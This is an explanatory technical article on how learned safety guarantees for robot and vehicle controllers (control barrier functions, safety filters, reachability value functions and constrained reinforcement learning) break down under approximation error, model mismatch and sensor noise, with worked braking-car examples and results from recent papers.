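# Why learned safe policies fail in practice: approximation error, model error and measurement noise

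## What a safety guarantee for a learned policy promises and assumes

A control policy is the rule a robot, vehicle or other machine uses to choose its next action based on information about its situation. Engineers long wrote these rules by hand. Many now train a neural network instead, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts the network towards the actions that earned more. The trained network can perform very well on average and still pick a disastrous action in a rare situation, which is hard to accept in a machine that drives, flies or works next to people.

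Control theorists therefore try to prove that the policy is safe. In a typical theorem, if the machine starts in one of a given set of states and each action passes a certain test, the machine never reaches a failure. The basic proof is very short. Because these theorems are correct, a machine with such a proof can fail only if some premise does not hold on the real machine.

### States, actions and the safe set

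*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the methods in use, defines the state x of a system as a set of variables sufficient to characterise it and predict its behaviour. For a car driving straight at a wall, these can be the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. The action u is what the controller can set in each control cycle. In this example, it is how hard the car brakes, up to a maximum of 5 m/s², which reduces the speed by 5 m/s every second. A dynamics model is a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), where k counts the time steps. The policy chooses u based on x.

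Failure, for this car, means that d falls below zero. It is tempting to call every other state safe, but that would be a mistake. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet and is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A car at 10 m/s, 5 m from the wall, is in the same trouble. At full braking it needs 2 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers v²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. The safe set, meaning the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, therefore contains only those states in which the distance is at least the stopping distance. One function expresses this:

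h(d, v) = d − v²/(2 × 5)

The value of h is the number of metres left after an emergency stop, and the safe set is where h ≥ 0.

The guarantee has to establish that the car stays in this set. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it for all later time. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) defines safety as forward invariance, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) likewise distinguishes it from stability, which concerns driving a system towards a point or a set. Forward invariance is popular because it can be established by checking a single step: if one step from anywhere in the set lands in the set again, so does every later step.

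Invariance alone is easy to achieve, though. A parked car stays safe by staying parked, and Hsu and colleagues remark that customers may return a robot that never moves. Engineers want a large safe set, ideally the maximal one, which contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure. In the car example, the maximal safe set is h ≥ 0, since the car cannot steer around the wall or exceed its maximum braking.

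### The barrier condition

A barrier function turns invariance into a test on single actions. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it, and the policy must choose each action so that

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − a) h(x), with 0 < a ≤ 1.

Under this condition, one step may use up at most the fraction a of the remaining margin. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states it in this form, with γ in place of a.

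The proof of safety is an induction. Suppose that h(x_k) ≥ 0 at some step k. Then

h(x_{k+1}) = h(f(x_k, u_k)) ≥ (1 − a) h(x_k) ≥ 0,

because 1 − a is not negative. So if the system starts with h(x_0) ≥ 0, h is at least zero after one step, hence after two, and so on without end. That is the whole argument.

The constant a sets how early the policy must react. With a = 1, the test forbids only crossing the boundary, so the policy may use up the whole margin in a single step. It has to correct early and gently when a is close to 0. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of values from 0.2 to 1 on an electric motor at Bosch. When the commanded voltage changed suddenly, smaller values produced earlier and smoother corrections.

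The same thing is easy to follow on the car. Suppose it brakes at b m/s² during one time step and covers s metres. Its squared speed then falls by 2bs, a standard result for constant deceleration, and putting this into h gives

h(next) = h(now) − (1 − b/5) s.

The margin h shrinks by one metre for every metre travelled without braking, and by half a metre for every metre travelled at half braking. At full braking, b = 5, h stays exactly constant until the car stops. Full braking therefore meets the barrier condition from every state in the safe set, whatever the value of a.

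With steps of 0.1 seconds and a = 0.1, a car at 10 m/s that coasts loses 1 m of margin per step, which the condition allows only if h is at least 10, that is, at 20 m from the wall or more. At 15 m, h is 5, a step may cost half a metre, and the car has to brake at about half strength. At 10 m it must brake fully. With a = 1 it could have coasted until 11 m from the wall and then slammed on the brakes. (A proof of this kind covers only the instants at which the controller acts, and Hsu and colleagues caution that one must also make sure of the time in between. For a car that only moves forward the gap is harmless: if it has not reached the wall by the end of a step, it did not reach it during the step.)

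### Where h comes from, and what a safety filter does with it

School physics supplies h for the car. For most machines nobody can write h down. A general recipe, known as Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes a safety value function V, the smallest margin to failure that the best controller can maintain from a given state onwards. Let ℓ(x) be the margin at the present moment, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Then, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, write it,

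V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later, and how bad the later part gets depends on the best action available now. For the car, ℓ is d. Its worst moment under the best policy comes when it stops, d − v²/10 metres from the wall, so V and h are the same function. By the equation, V(x) is never larger than the best V one step later, so some action always keeps the value from falling. V can therefore serve as a barrier function inside the safe set.

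Exact methods compute V on a grid over all state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wabersich and colleagues put the usual limit at fewer than six variables. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. Nakamura and colleagues note that these approximations perform well in experiments but lack formal guarantees. So a "learned safe policy" may contain up to three learned parts: the policy itself, the function h or V, and the dynamics model f.

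A safety filter uses h at run time to check each action before it passes from the policy to the motors. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − a) h(x). If the proposed action already satisfies this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. If a network proposes full throttle in front of the wall, the car will brake instead. A perfect filter uses the exact maximal safe set and overrides only actions that would leave it. Hsu and colleagues show that the best policy behind such a filter performs as well as the best safe policy without one.

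This division of labour is attractive because the guarantee no longer depends on the policy network, which may be very large and opaque. The guarantee still depends on everything in the filter's inequality: the function h, the model f and the state x.

### Why a limit on expected cost is a weaker promise

Much work on safe reinforcement learning offers a different kind of assurance. Its standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for unsafe events. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold.

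"Expected" means averaged over all runs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives 25 as an example of a commonly used cost threshold in the simulated tasks of Safety Gymnasium. A policy meets that threshold if it incurs a cost of 25 in every run, but also if it incurs no cost in 99 runs and 2,500 in one. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must not overheat, where the constraint keeps average overheating down over many episodes but does not prohibit any individual instance. Better optimisation does not solve this, because individual trajectories can break the limit even under the optimal solution, according to *Safe Score Matching* (2026). *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) observes that many of these algorithms do not by themselves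 guarantee forward invariance, which means that a trajectory starting in the safe set stays there.

None of this is a defect in some applications, such as Wagner and colleagues' example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out, where an occasional overrun is tolerable. A chance constraint falls between an expected cost and an every-step guarantee. It requires the probability of staying safe for the whole run to be at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues think this suits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a car, because the events that kill people in traffic are individually so unlikely that a statistical assessment can miss them.

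Setting the cost threshold to zero restores the every-step promise in theory, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero therefore means that violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues take this approach and prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to zero cost in problems with finitely many states, provided that a zero-cost policy exists. For the gradient-based version that runs on a computer, they prove only local improvements under certain conditions. This approach still differs from the barrier approach in what an engineer can check. A filter can test the barrier condition for a single state and action before the machine moves, whereas expected cost depends on all possible runs and in practice has to be estimated from a sample.

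### What the proof takes for granted

The induction proof needs the barrier inequality to hold at every state in the safe set, not just at nearly all of them or at those in the training data, because the step from k to k + 1 must work from any state the system might be in. The proof also takes the next state to be f(x_k, u_k), which is valid only if the model matches the real system exactly. Finally, it assumes that the controller evaluates the condition at the true state x_k, but a real controller has only an estimate from its sensors. Hsu and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the state "always a simplification", though an acceptable one in many settings.

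Alan and colleagues encountered the second of these problems, an inexact model, with a heavy truck. Their barrier-based controller kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in simulation. But the real truck's braking system did not match the model, and the design that didn't correct for this mismatch led to a safety violation and a collision when the vehicle ahead braked hard.

Such guarantees are still meaningful. Hsu and colleagues describe a guarantee as a set of conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not happen, and complain that critics often misread this and accuse the field of seeking "absolute safety". This seems right, but the guarantee then depends on its conditions, and none of the three holds exactly on a real machine with a neural network in the loop. It would therefore be useful to know how much of the conclusion remains true when they hold only approximately.

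### Missing the condition by a little

A fair amount survives, and there is a formula for it. A network error, a wrong model and a noisy state estimate all have the same immediate effect, which is that the real next state falls short of the barrier condition by some amount. Let e be the largest shortfall in any one step. Then

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − a) h(x_k) − e.

Applying this k times from the start gives

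h(x_k) ≥ (1 − a)^k h(x_0) − e [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^{k−1}].

The bracket is a geometric sum equal to (1 − (1 − a)^k)/a, so it never exceeds 1/a. If the system starts in the safe set, the first term is not negative, so h can fall as low as −e/a but no lower.

With a = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the floor is −0.5, ten times the error of a single step. A system that starts on the boundary and falls short by the full 0.05 at every step reaches about −0.33 after ten steps and is practically at the floor after fifty. It stops there because, at h = −e/a, the condition requires h to recover by a × (e/a) = e in each step, and the error cancels that recovery. Reducing a to 0.01 makes interventions very gentle but lowers the floor to −5.

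The result has appeared in several forms. An early one is in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), which derived robustness to disturbances from the fact that a suitable barrier function pulls the state back towards the safe set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) supplied the concept of input-to-state safety, in which a larger disturbance means a larger invariant set. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, prove the discrete-time floor for random disturbances of bounded size. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove it for controllers that work on a compressed description of the state. In their version, e is the error of the simplified model multiplied by the steepness of h.

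The floor is a worst case. Cosner and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional system with a = 0.01 and random disturbances between −1 and 1, for which the formula gives a floor of −100. If the disturbances are uniform and independent, the long-run standard deviation of h is only about 4, so the system almost never gets near the floor. Their own bounds take advantage of this and are much less pessimistic. But independent errors with mean zero are an optimistic assumption for a neural network, which tends to make the same mistake each time it meets the same state. And if the disturbances are unbounded, there is no floor. Cosner and colleagues describe a system with Gaussian noise that, even with the best possible controller, has at least a 30% chance of leaving the safe set at every step.

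### Beyond the boundary

When h is negative, the barrier condition requires it to increase, instead of only limiting how much it can fall. For example, at h = −0.5 and a = 0.1, the next value must be at least −0.45. The derivation of −e/a uses the inequality at these states, so the condition must hold outside the original safe set, at least down to the floor. Nakamura and colleagues point out that work which uses safety value functions as barriers often imposes the condition only inside the set. That is enough for invariance under perfect conditions, but it doesn't ensure that a state outside the set moves back towards it.

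The braking car has this weakness. Full braking is the strongest action available, and it only keeps h constant, so a car at −0.5 can do no better than stay at −0.5, and errors add up. A stop from 10 m/s takes 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the car starts on the boundary and loses 0.05 m at each step, it ends up 1 m past the point where it should have stopped, twice the half metre that the formula would give.

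Even where the floor holds, the set that the system never leaves is now h ≥ −0.5, which for a car at rest includes positions half a metre inside the wall. Lutkus and colleagues therefore assume in their theorem that the enlarged set still lies within the truly safe one. To satisfy this assumption, the designer shrinks the original set beforehand, which leaves room for the enlargement.

For the car this takes two changes. One is to keep half a metre in hand, to absorb the floor. The other is to plan with weaker brakes than the car really has, say 4 m/s² instead of 5, so that full braking leaves something over for recovery:

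h̃(d, v) = d − 0.5 − v²/(2 × 4)

Under full braking, h̃ rises by a quarter of the distance covered. At 10 m/s that is about 0.24 m per step, well above the 0.05 m that the condition requires at h̃ = −0.5. Below roughly 2.3 m/s, the car covers too little distance per step for h̃ to rise by the full amount required, so another 0.25 m of margin is needed to cover roughly the last five steps. In total, the car at 10 m/s must now keep 13.25 m from the wall, compared with 10 m in the ideal proof.

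Wabersich and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in general terms. A design that can recover from larger disturbances certifies a smaller set as safe, and its filter interferes more in normal operation. In their simulation of five linked pendulums, they certified a copy of the robust set scaled by 0.9. This allowed the filter to bring the system back from starting points outside the certified set, even when the input commands were random. The protection covers only errors up to the size assumed in the design. If the car's actual error is 0.1 m per step instead of 0.05 m, the floor drops to −1, and the half-metre margin is only half of what the proof needs.

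## How a small approximation error becomes an unsafe action

To choose a margin, the designer has to know how large a learned function's error can be. The training loss is a poor guide to this. For a network that approximates h, the loss is usually the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct value, averaged over the training states. This average can be low when the error is small in typical states, even if it is large in a few others.

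### Average error and worst-case error

The induction proof depends on a network's largest error, and two networks with the same loss can have very different largest errors. Suppose a network is exact in 99% of states and 0.5 m too high in the remaining 1%. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 m², or 0.05 m after taking the square root, which is small for a car that needs 10 m to stop. A second network that is wrong by 0.05 m in every state has the same loss. A margin of 0.05 m covers the second network's error, but the first needs a margin of 0.5 m.

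Further training can still leave large errors in rare states. If the loss falls by a factor of 100, the root-mean-square error is 0.005 m, but the error can still be half a metre in one state out of 10,000.

If the filter is wrong in 1% of states, the risk of an unsafe action can be higher than 1%. A stop from 10 m/s takes 20 steps, and a car that brakes at the last moment spends all of them on the boundary of the safe set. A single overestimate of the safety margin during those steps is enough to make the stop unsafe, because full braking cannot recover lost margin. Training may also steer a policy towards states where the filter is too lenient, since a policy rewarded for speed gains from them.

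Universal approximation theorems guarantee that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some sufficiently large network stays within the tolerance at every point. This worst-case bound is the kind of guarantee safety requires, but it only establishes that suitable weights exist. The theorems do not guarantee that training on a finite sample will find those weights, and they provide no test of whether a particular trained network has them. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the errors that remain in practice to insufficient data, a loss that does not match the goal, and imperfect optimisation.

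### False-safe states

If the learned h is too low, the car brakes earlier than necessary and loses some time. If it is too high, the model classifies some unsafe states as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) calls these false-safe states.

Suppose the car's network has learned a stopping distance that is 0.5 m too short:

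ĥ(d, v) = d − v²/(2 × 5) + 0.5

At 10 m/s the learned stopping distance is 9.5 m and the true one is 10 m, so every distance in between is false-safe. With a = 1, the filter can let the car coast until it is 9.5 m from the wall before braking fully. The squared speed at the wall is then 100 − 2 × 5 × 9.5 = 5, so the car hits it at about 2.2 m/s, or 8 km/h. Full braking keeps h constant, and therefore ĥ as well, so the filter computes ĥ = 0 and the barrier condition holds at every step until the impact.

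This case fits the formula for the per-step error e. Putting ĥ = h + 0.5 into the barrier condition gives

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) h(now) − 0.5a.

So e is 0.5a, and the floor −e/a is −0.5 for every a. The only effect of an error that is the same everywhere is to move the boundary by the size of that error.

Errors that vary from state to state cause a different problem. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 9.6 m from the wall, in a small region of states where the network's output is 0.5 m too high. The network outputs +0.1. One step later the car has left that region, and the output, now accurate, is −0.4. No braking can raise it to zero or above, so no action passes the test and the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Errors in very few states can thus destroy what control theorists call recursive feasibility, the property that an admissible action always exists.

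### How errors grow when a network learns from its own predictions

Computing the squared error above requires the correct values, which are unknown for most machines. Training programs therefore usually rely on bootstrapping, which computes the target for one state from the network's own output at the next state. Engineers can then measure the residual, which is the difference between the network's output and this target. They cannot measure the difference between the output and the true value, which can be much larger than the residual.

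The standard calculation concerns the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning, V(x) = max_u [R(x, u) + γ V(f(x, u))]. Here R is the reward for one step, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let TV stand for the right-hand side, so that the true function satisfies V = TV. If two functions differ by at most E everywhere, their right-hand sides differ by at most γE, because the next state's value enters with the factor γ. Now let V̂ be a learned function whose residual is at most r in every state, and let E be its largest error. Then

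E ≤ max |V̂ − TV̂| + max |TV̂ − TV| ≤ r + γE,

and therefore E ≤ r/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the error can be as much as 100 times the residual. A network that is 1 m too high in every state reaches this limit, because its targets are 0.99 m too high and the residual is only 1 cm. For repeated updates, He and colleagues use the same bound. If every update misses its target by at most r, the error eventually settles at or below r/(1 − γ).

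The safety value function is in a worse position. Its equation, V = min{ℓ, max_u V(f)}, contains no discount. With γ = 1, the formula gives no finite bound. Each step of a manoeuvre can add another r, which comes to about 20r for a stop of 20 steps and has no limit for a manoeuvre without end. A common remedy is to discount this equation too:

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max_u V_γ(f(x, u)) }

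Discounting restores the bound r/(1 − γ), but it also biases the value towards classifying unsafe states as safe. It mixes a little of the present margin into the value, and that margin is large while the wall is still far away. For the car at 10 m/s and exactly 10 m from the wall, V is 0. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, V_γ is about 0.69 m. Even a perfect solution of the discounted equation would therefore classify the car as safe until it is almost 0.7 m too close. A γ nearer to 1 reduces this bias but weakens the error bound. How much the bias matters depends on the system. In a simulated vehicle, He and colleagues obtained similar boundaries with and without the discount.

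### Constrained policy optimisation and what it approximated

The factor 1/(1 − γ) also limited an influential early guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) studies the constrained Markov decision process, where the expected total cost must stay below a limit. The paper first derives a policy update that never lowers the expected reward and always keeps the cost within the limit. This is much stronger than a guarantee about only the finished policy, because a robot trained this way would respect the limit while still learning.

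The difficulty is that this update penalises any change to the policy, and the penalty becomes very steep as γ approaches 1. The resulting steps are too small to be useful. The practical algorithm therefore drops the penalty and uses a trust region: the new policy may differ from the old one by at most δ, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In exchange, the guarantee becomes a bound on the violation:

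expected cost ≤ limit + √(2δ) γ c / (1 − γ)²

Here c is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action in place of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is 1,400 times c, so the bound is correct but excludes almost nothing.

The algorithm makes further approximations. It evaluates the new policy on states that the old policy visited, because it has no data from the new one yet. It also replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, as *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) summarises. All of these approximations are accurate only close to the old policy. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which presents a later algorithm of the same family, states that approximation errors can leave the update problem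 without a solution or produce an update that violates the original constraints. That algorithm adds a recovery step that only reduces the cost, followed by a search for a step short enough to satisfy the constraints.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave constrained policy optimisation a harder test in Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. The method failed to keep the cost within the limit in nearly all of the tasks, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei blamed on its approximation errors. Simpler Lagrangian methods, which raise the penalty on cost until the average cost falls to the limit, did better.

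A policy trained with a penalty for violating constraints can still violate them in individual runs. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a fixed penalty, and it broke the constraints in 7% of cluttered simulated courses.

### How much margin a given error requires

For barrier functions there is a more usable result, which converts an error in the learned function into a required margin. It concerns state–action barrier functions. An ordinary filter computes h(f(x, u)) and therefore needs the model f. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, proposed a function Q(x, u) that rates an action in a state directly, at first to make the filter's optimisation faster. Their 2025 paper learns Q from recorded transitions, so that the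 filter needs no model at all. With signs as in the braking example, an action passes if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, and one can build such a function from a barrier function h:

Q(x, u) = min{ ℓ(x), h(f(x, u)) / (1 − a) }

The theorem assumes that the learned Q̂ differs from Q by at most ε for every state and every action. It also assumes that a is strictly between 0 and 1 and that some action meets the barrier condition everywhere in the region considered, including outside the safe set. The plain h of the braking car fails this last requirement, as the previous section showed. Under these assumptions, the designer makes two changes:

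- The filter accepts every action with Q̂(x, u) ≥ −ε(2 − a)/a, instead of requiring at least zero.
- The designer constructs h for a stricter constraint, which keeps an extra distance D = 2ε(1 − a)/a from failure.

The filter is made more lenient to allow for the network's error because it must have an acceptable action at every step, a property called recursive feasibility. From any state with h ≥ −D, the barrier condition guarantees an action with Q ≥ −D. The network's output for that action is at least −D − ε, which equals −ε(2 − a)/a, so the relaxed filter always has an action to accept. Any action it accepts has a true Q of at least −ε(2 − a)/a − ε = −2ε/a. Multiplying by 1 − a gives h(next) ≥ −D. The system therefore never leaves the set h ≥ −D, and the stricter constraint ensures that this whole set is safe.

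With a = 0.1, D is 18 times ε. A designer who mistakes the root-mean-square error of 0.05 m for ε would add 0.9 m, but if the largest error is 0.5 m, the theorem requires 9 m. Raising a to 0.5 reduces D to 2ε but makes interventions later and harsher.

He and colleagues tested a variant of the theorem on a simulated vehicle among four obstacles. The network learned from an expert controller that steered towards the goal and away from obstacles. The variant requires a margin of 2ε/a. They chose a = 0.9 and found ε = 0.083, so the required margin was 0.18, and they used 0.2. With a = 0.1, the same ε would require a margin of 1.66. No state could satisfy that, because the constraints also require the vehicle's speed to lie between 0 and 1. He and colleagues warn that the tightened set can become empty.

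The theorem does not cover a Q learned by reinforcement learning, because that approach seeks the maximal safe set through the undiscounted equation, where a = 0 and the theorem's constants involve a division by zero. In the simulation, it produced a larger safe set than the expert-guided version. Four controllers were each run with this filter from 141 states inside the learned set. Three never violated a constraint. The fourth did so from five of the states, which makes those five false-safe for that controller.

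### Making the error fall on the cautious side

Since the size of the error is so hard to control, two papers from 2026 try to control its sign. They learn a function W that lies below the true safety value. In discrete time, two inequalities are sufficient for this:

W(x) ≤ ℓ(x) and max_u W(f(x, u)) ≥ W(x)

From a state with W ≥ 0, the controller takes the maximising action at each step. W never falls, and the margin ℓ is never below W, so the system stays safe forever. Such a function is called a subsolution. It can be far below V, but the only effect is to exclude some safe states. Both papers use the continuous-time version over a finite horizon.

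The usual training method, DeepReach, penalises any deviation from the equation for V equally in both directions. Jang and Xiao prove that this is risky. In problems without disturbances, a function that has the correct values at the end of the horizon and satisfies the equation at almost every point can lie above V but never below it. The overestimates arise at kinks, where the function has no derivative and which randomly chosen training points practically never hit. Real networks fit the equation less closely and err in both directions. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found DeepReach's output at or below the true value in 66% of states in one benchmark and 47% in another.

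ConDR (Conservative DeepReach) changes the network's output to the present margin minus a positive quantity, so the first inequality holds for any weights. It also changes the loss to penalise violations of the second inequality heavily and to target a small surplus m instead of exact equality. Further terms keep the network from classifying every state as unsafe. The exact solution of this modified problem lies below V by at most m times the remaining time. A trained network only approximates that solution, so it is likely, but not certain, to underestimate V.

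ConDR classified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did. In a two-aircraft pursuit described by three variables, the share was 0.22% for DeepReach and 0.09% for ConDR, which made no such errors in four of five training runs. In a six-variable version, the share was 1.23% for DeepReach and 0.06% for ConDR. ConDR also classified few safe states as unsafe, though more than DeepReach did, with 0.71% against 0.59% in the three-variable pursuit and 0.65% against 0.32% in the six-variable one. Givens and colleagues then used the learned functions as safety filters and counted collisions.

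| Simulated system | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cars, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

All the aircraft runs in the table started in states that an exact solver had confirmed as safe. No exact solution exists for the cars or the quadrotor, so some of their runs may have started in states from which no policy could have stayed safe.

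The 7.8% needs explaining, because the same network misclassified almost no unsafe states. A filter also has to choose the evasive action, which it derives from the slope of the learned function, and the slope can be wrong even where the sign is right. An extreme case supports this explanation. Without the term that keeps the function close to V, the network classified every state as unsafe. It therefore had no false-safe states, but 34.8% of the three-variable runs with its filter had a collision, about twice the rate without a filter. The false-safe rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a filter.

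Jang and Xiao apply the same principle to a harder task, in which one network must handle any arrangement of obstacles without retraining. The network takes as input only the obstacles that the robot could reach in the remaining time, up to a maximum of six. Training enlarges the set classified as safe as far as the inequality allows, while a search looks for the worst violations and feeds them back into training.

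In tests on a simulated car with a limited turning rate, the network produced no false-safe states or collisions in nine obstacle settings, and it recovered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set. On separate scenes used to compare training objectives, training on the equation alone missed 0.69% of the safe set, but left false-safe states and a collision rate of 0.14%. The one-sided version had no false-safe states or collisions and missed only slightly more of the safe set, 0.89%.

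In crowded scenes, where more than six obstacles are within reach, the method merges neighbouring obstacles into larger disks, and recovery drops to between 86% and 94%. False-safe states also reappeared in one of these scenes, and the car collided in 2 of 48,000 runs in the setting with eight obstacles. With a ten-variable quadrotor, collision rates ranged from 0.004% to 0.16%, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. Among dense obstacles, the quadrotor's network left out 21% of the reference safe set. These collision rates are averages over starting points that are mostly far from any obstacle. From states within half a metre of an obstacle, the rate was 0.3% to 0.5%.

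### Bounds that nobody can fill in

Each of these methods would give a proof if one number were known. Jang and Xiao do not try to supply it, and write that "No formal soundness is asserted". He and colleagues need the error bound ε to hold at every state and action. They checked their value of 0.083 on all training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality to extend it to the whole region. The inequality can limit how often larger errors occur, but it does not rule them out. A limit on how steeply the functions change could cover the points between samples, but He and colleagues consider such limits hard to obtain for a neural network and questionable for unknown dynamics.

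Givens and colleagues state that if the residual violates the inequality by at most r at every state and time, raising the threshold for "safe" from zero to r times the length of the horizon is enough. They add that finitely many samples can only give a probabilistic estimate of r. For the quadrotor, 200,000 samples gave r = 0.158, which holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the domain. In the remaining 1% the violation can be any size, so a network that is half a metre too optimistic in 1% of states could pass such a check.

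## Why training data are scarcest where safety is decided

In reinforcement learning, a 1% share of bad states usually lies close to failure, which makes it more worrying than a random 1%. This happens because the policy collects its own training data, and a policy that has learned to stop before the wall seldom gets near it. The data then thin out around h = 0, where the filter's accuracy matters most. Networks that must cover many scenes have a similar problem with rare arrangements of obstacles, which Jang and Xiao name as a source of false-safe states.

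### The safety paradox

Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that safety training undermines itself, a problem they call the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, so the function that separates safe from unsafe states has fewer examples to learn from. That function then becomes less accurate, which makes the policy less safe again. Rewards don't cause this problem, because a policy that earns more reward also collects more examples of how to earn it.

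Their analysis uses the constraint decay function. Let N be the number of steps until the first violation when the policy starts in state x. Then

F(x) = E[γ^N], with 0 < γ < 1.

F is 1 if x already violates the constraint and 0 if the policy never violates it starting from x. With γ = 0.97, the value in the experiments, F is 0.74 if a violation is certain to occur in 10 steps and 0.05 if it is certain to occur in 100. Unlike the safety value function V, F describes the current policy rather than the best possible one.

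The simplest way to estimate F(x) is to run the policy K times from x and average γ^N. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected relative error of this estimate is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ is the mean of N and σ² its variance. K and γ stay fixed during training, so only μ and σ can change the bound. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises and γ^μ in the denominator shrinks. It is less obvious that σ² should rise too.

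The argument for this divides the distance to the violation into bands. If the distance changes by at most one band per step, a run must cross every band in turn, and N is the sum of the crossing times. A state farther away has more bands ahead of it, each adding a random delay, so its variance is larger. Now suppose that the policy moves closer to the violation with probability p and away from it otherwise. By the law of total variance,

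σ²(x) = p σ²(closer) + (1 − p) σ²(farther) + p(1 − p) [μ(closer) − μ(farther)]².

A safer policy has a smaller p, which shifts weight from the smaller variance to the larger one. As p falls towards 0.5, p(1 − p) also grows. So σ²(x) rises, and the proof repeats this argument for every state.

The two theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Both policies eventually violate the constraint from the states in question, after a number of steps with finite mean and variance.
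- A continuous distance to the violation exists, and one step changes it by a limited amount.
- Far from the violation, the time to cross the first band correlates only weakly with the time to cross the rest.
- Both policies move closer with probability at least 0.5, and the safer one never has the higher probability.

The result therefore compares bad policies with less bad ones. It does not apply to states from which the policy is safe, where every run gives exactly zero. The proof also assumes that changing the policy in one state leaves the variance in all other states unchanged, although runs from those states can pass through the altered one.

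A random walk leads to the same conclusion without the shortcut. A walker starts at 0, a violation occurs at position L, and each step goes towards it with probability p. Let m be the mean time to gain one position. With probability p this takes one step. Otherwise the walker has used one step and must now gain two positions, so m = p + (1 − p)(1 + 2m), which gives m = 1/(2p − 1). The corresponding variance is 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. For L positions, both are L times as large. (Yang and colleagues multiply the variance by L², but the variances of independent delays simply add up. The direction of the result is the same.)

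For L = 10, the walker needs an average of 12.5 steps at p = 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and 50 steps at p = 0.6, with a standard deviation of 35. With γ = 0.97 and 100 runs, the bound on the relative error rises from about 2% to more than 500%. The bound greatly exaggerates the increase. The true root-mean-square error, which can be calculated exactly for the random walk, also rises, but only from 0.8% to 6%. However, 100 runs of the safer walker (p = 0.6) take four times as many steps. If both walkers are limited to 1,250 steps, the safer one completes only about 25 runs, and its error is 12%.

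### A second policy trained to fail

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to violate the constraint as soon as possible. When the learned function classifies more than 95% of recent samples as safe, this dual policy takes over half of the data collection. The total number of samples stays the same.

The dual policy's data over-represent states and actions that the original policy would rarely produce. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability under the original policy divided by its probability under the dual policy. For a state late in a run, the weight is the product of the probability ratios for all actions so far. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003, so the sample has almost no effect. The algorithm therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two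 policies, so that the dual policy stays near the usual route while still passing through hazards along the way.

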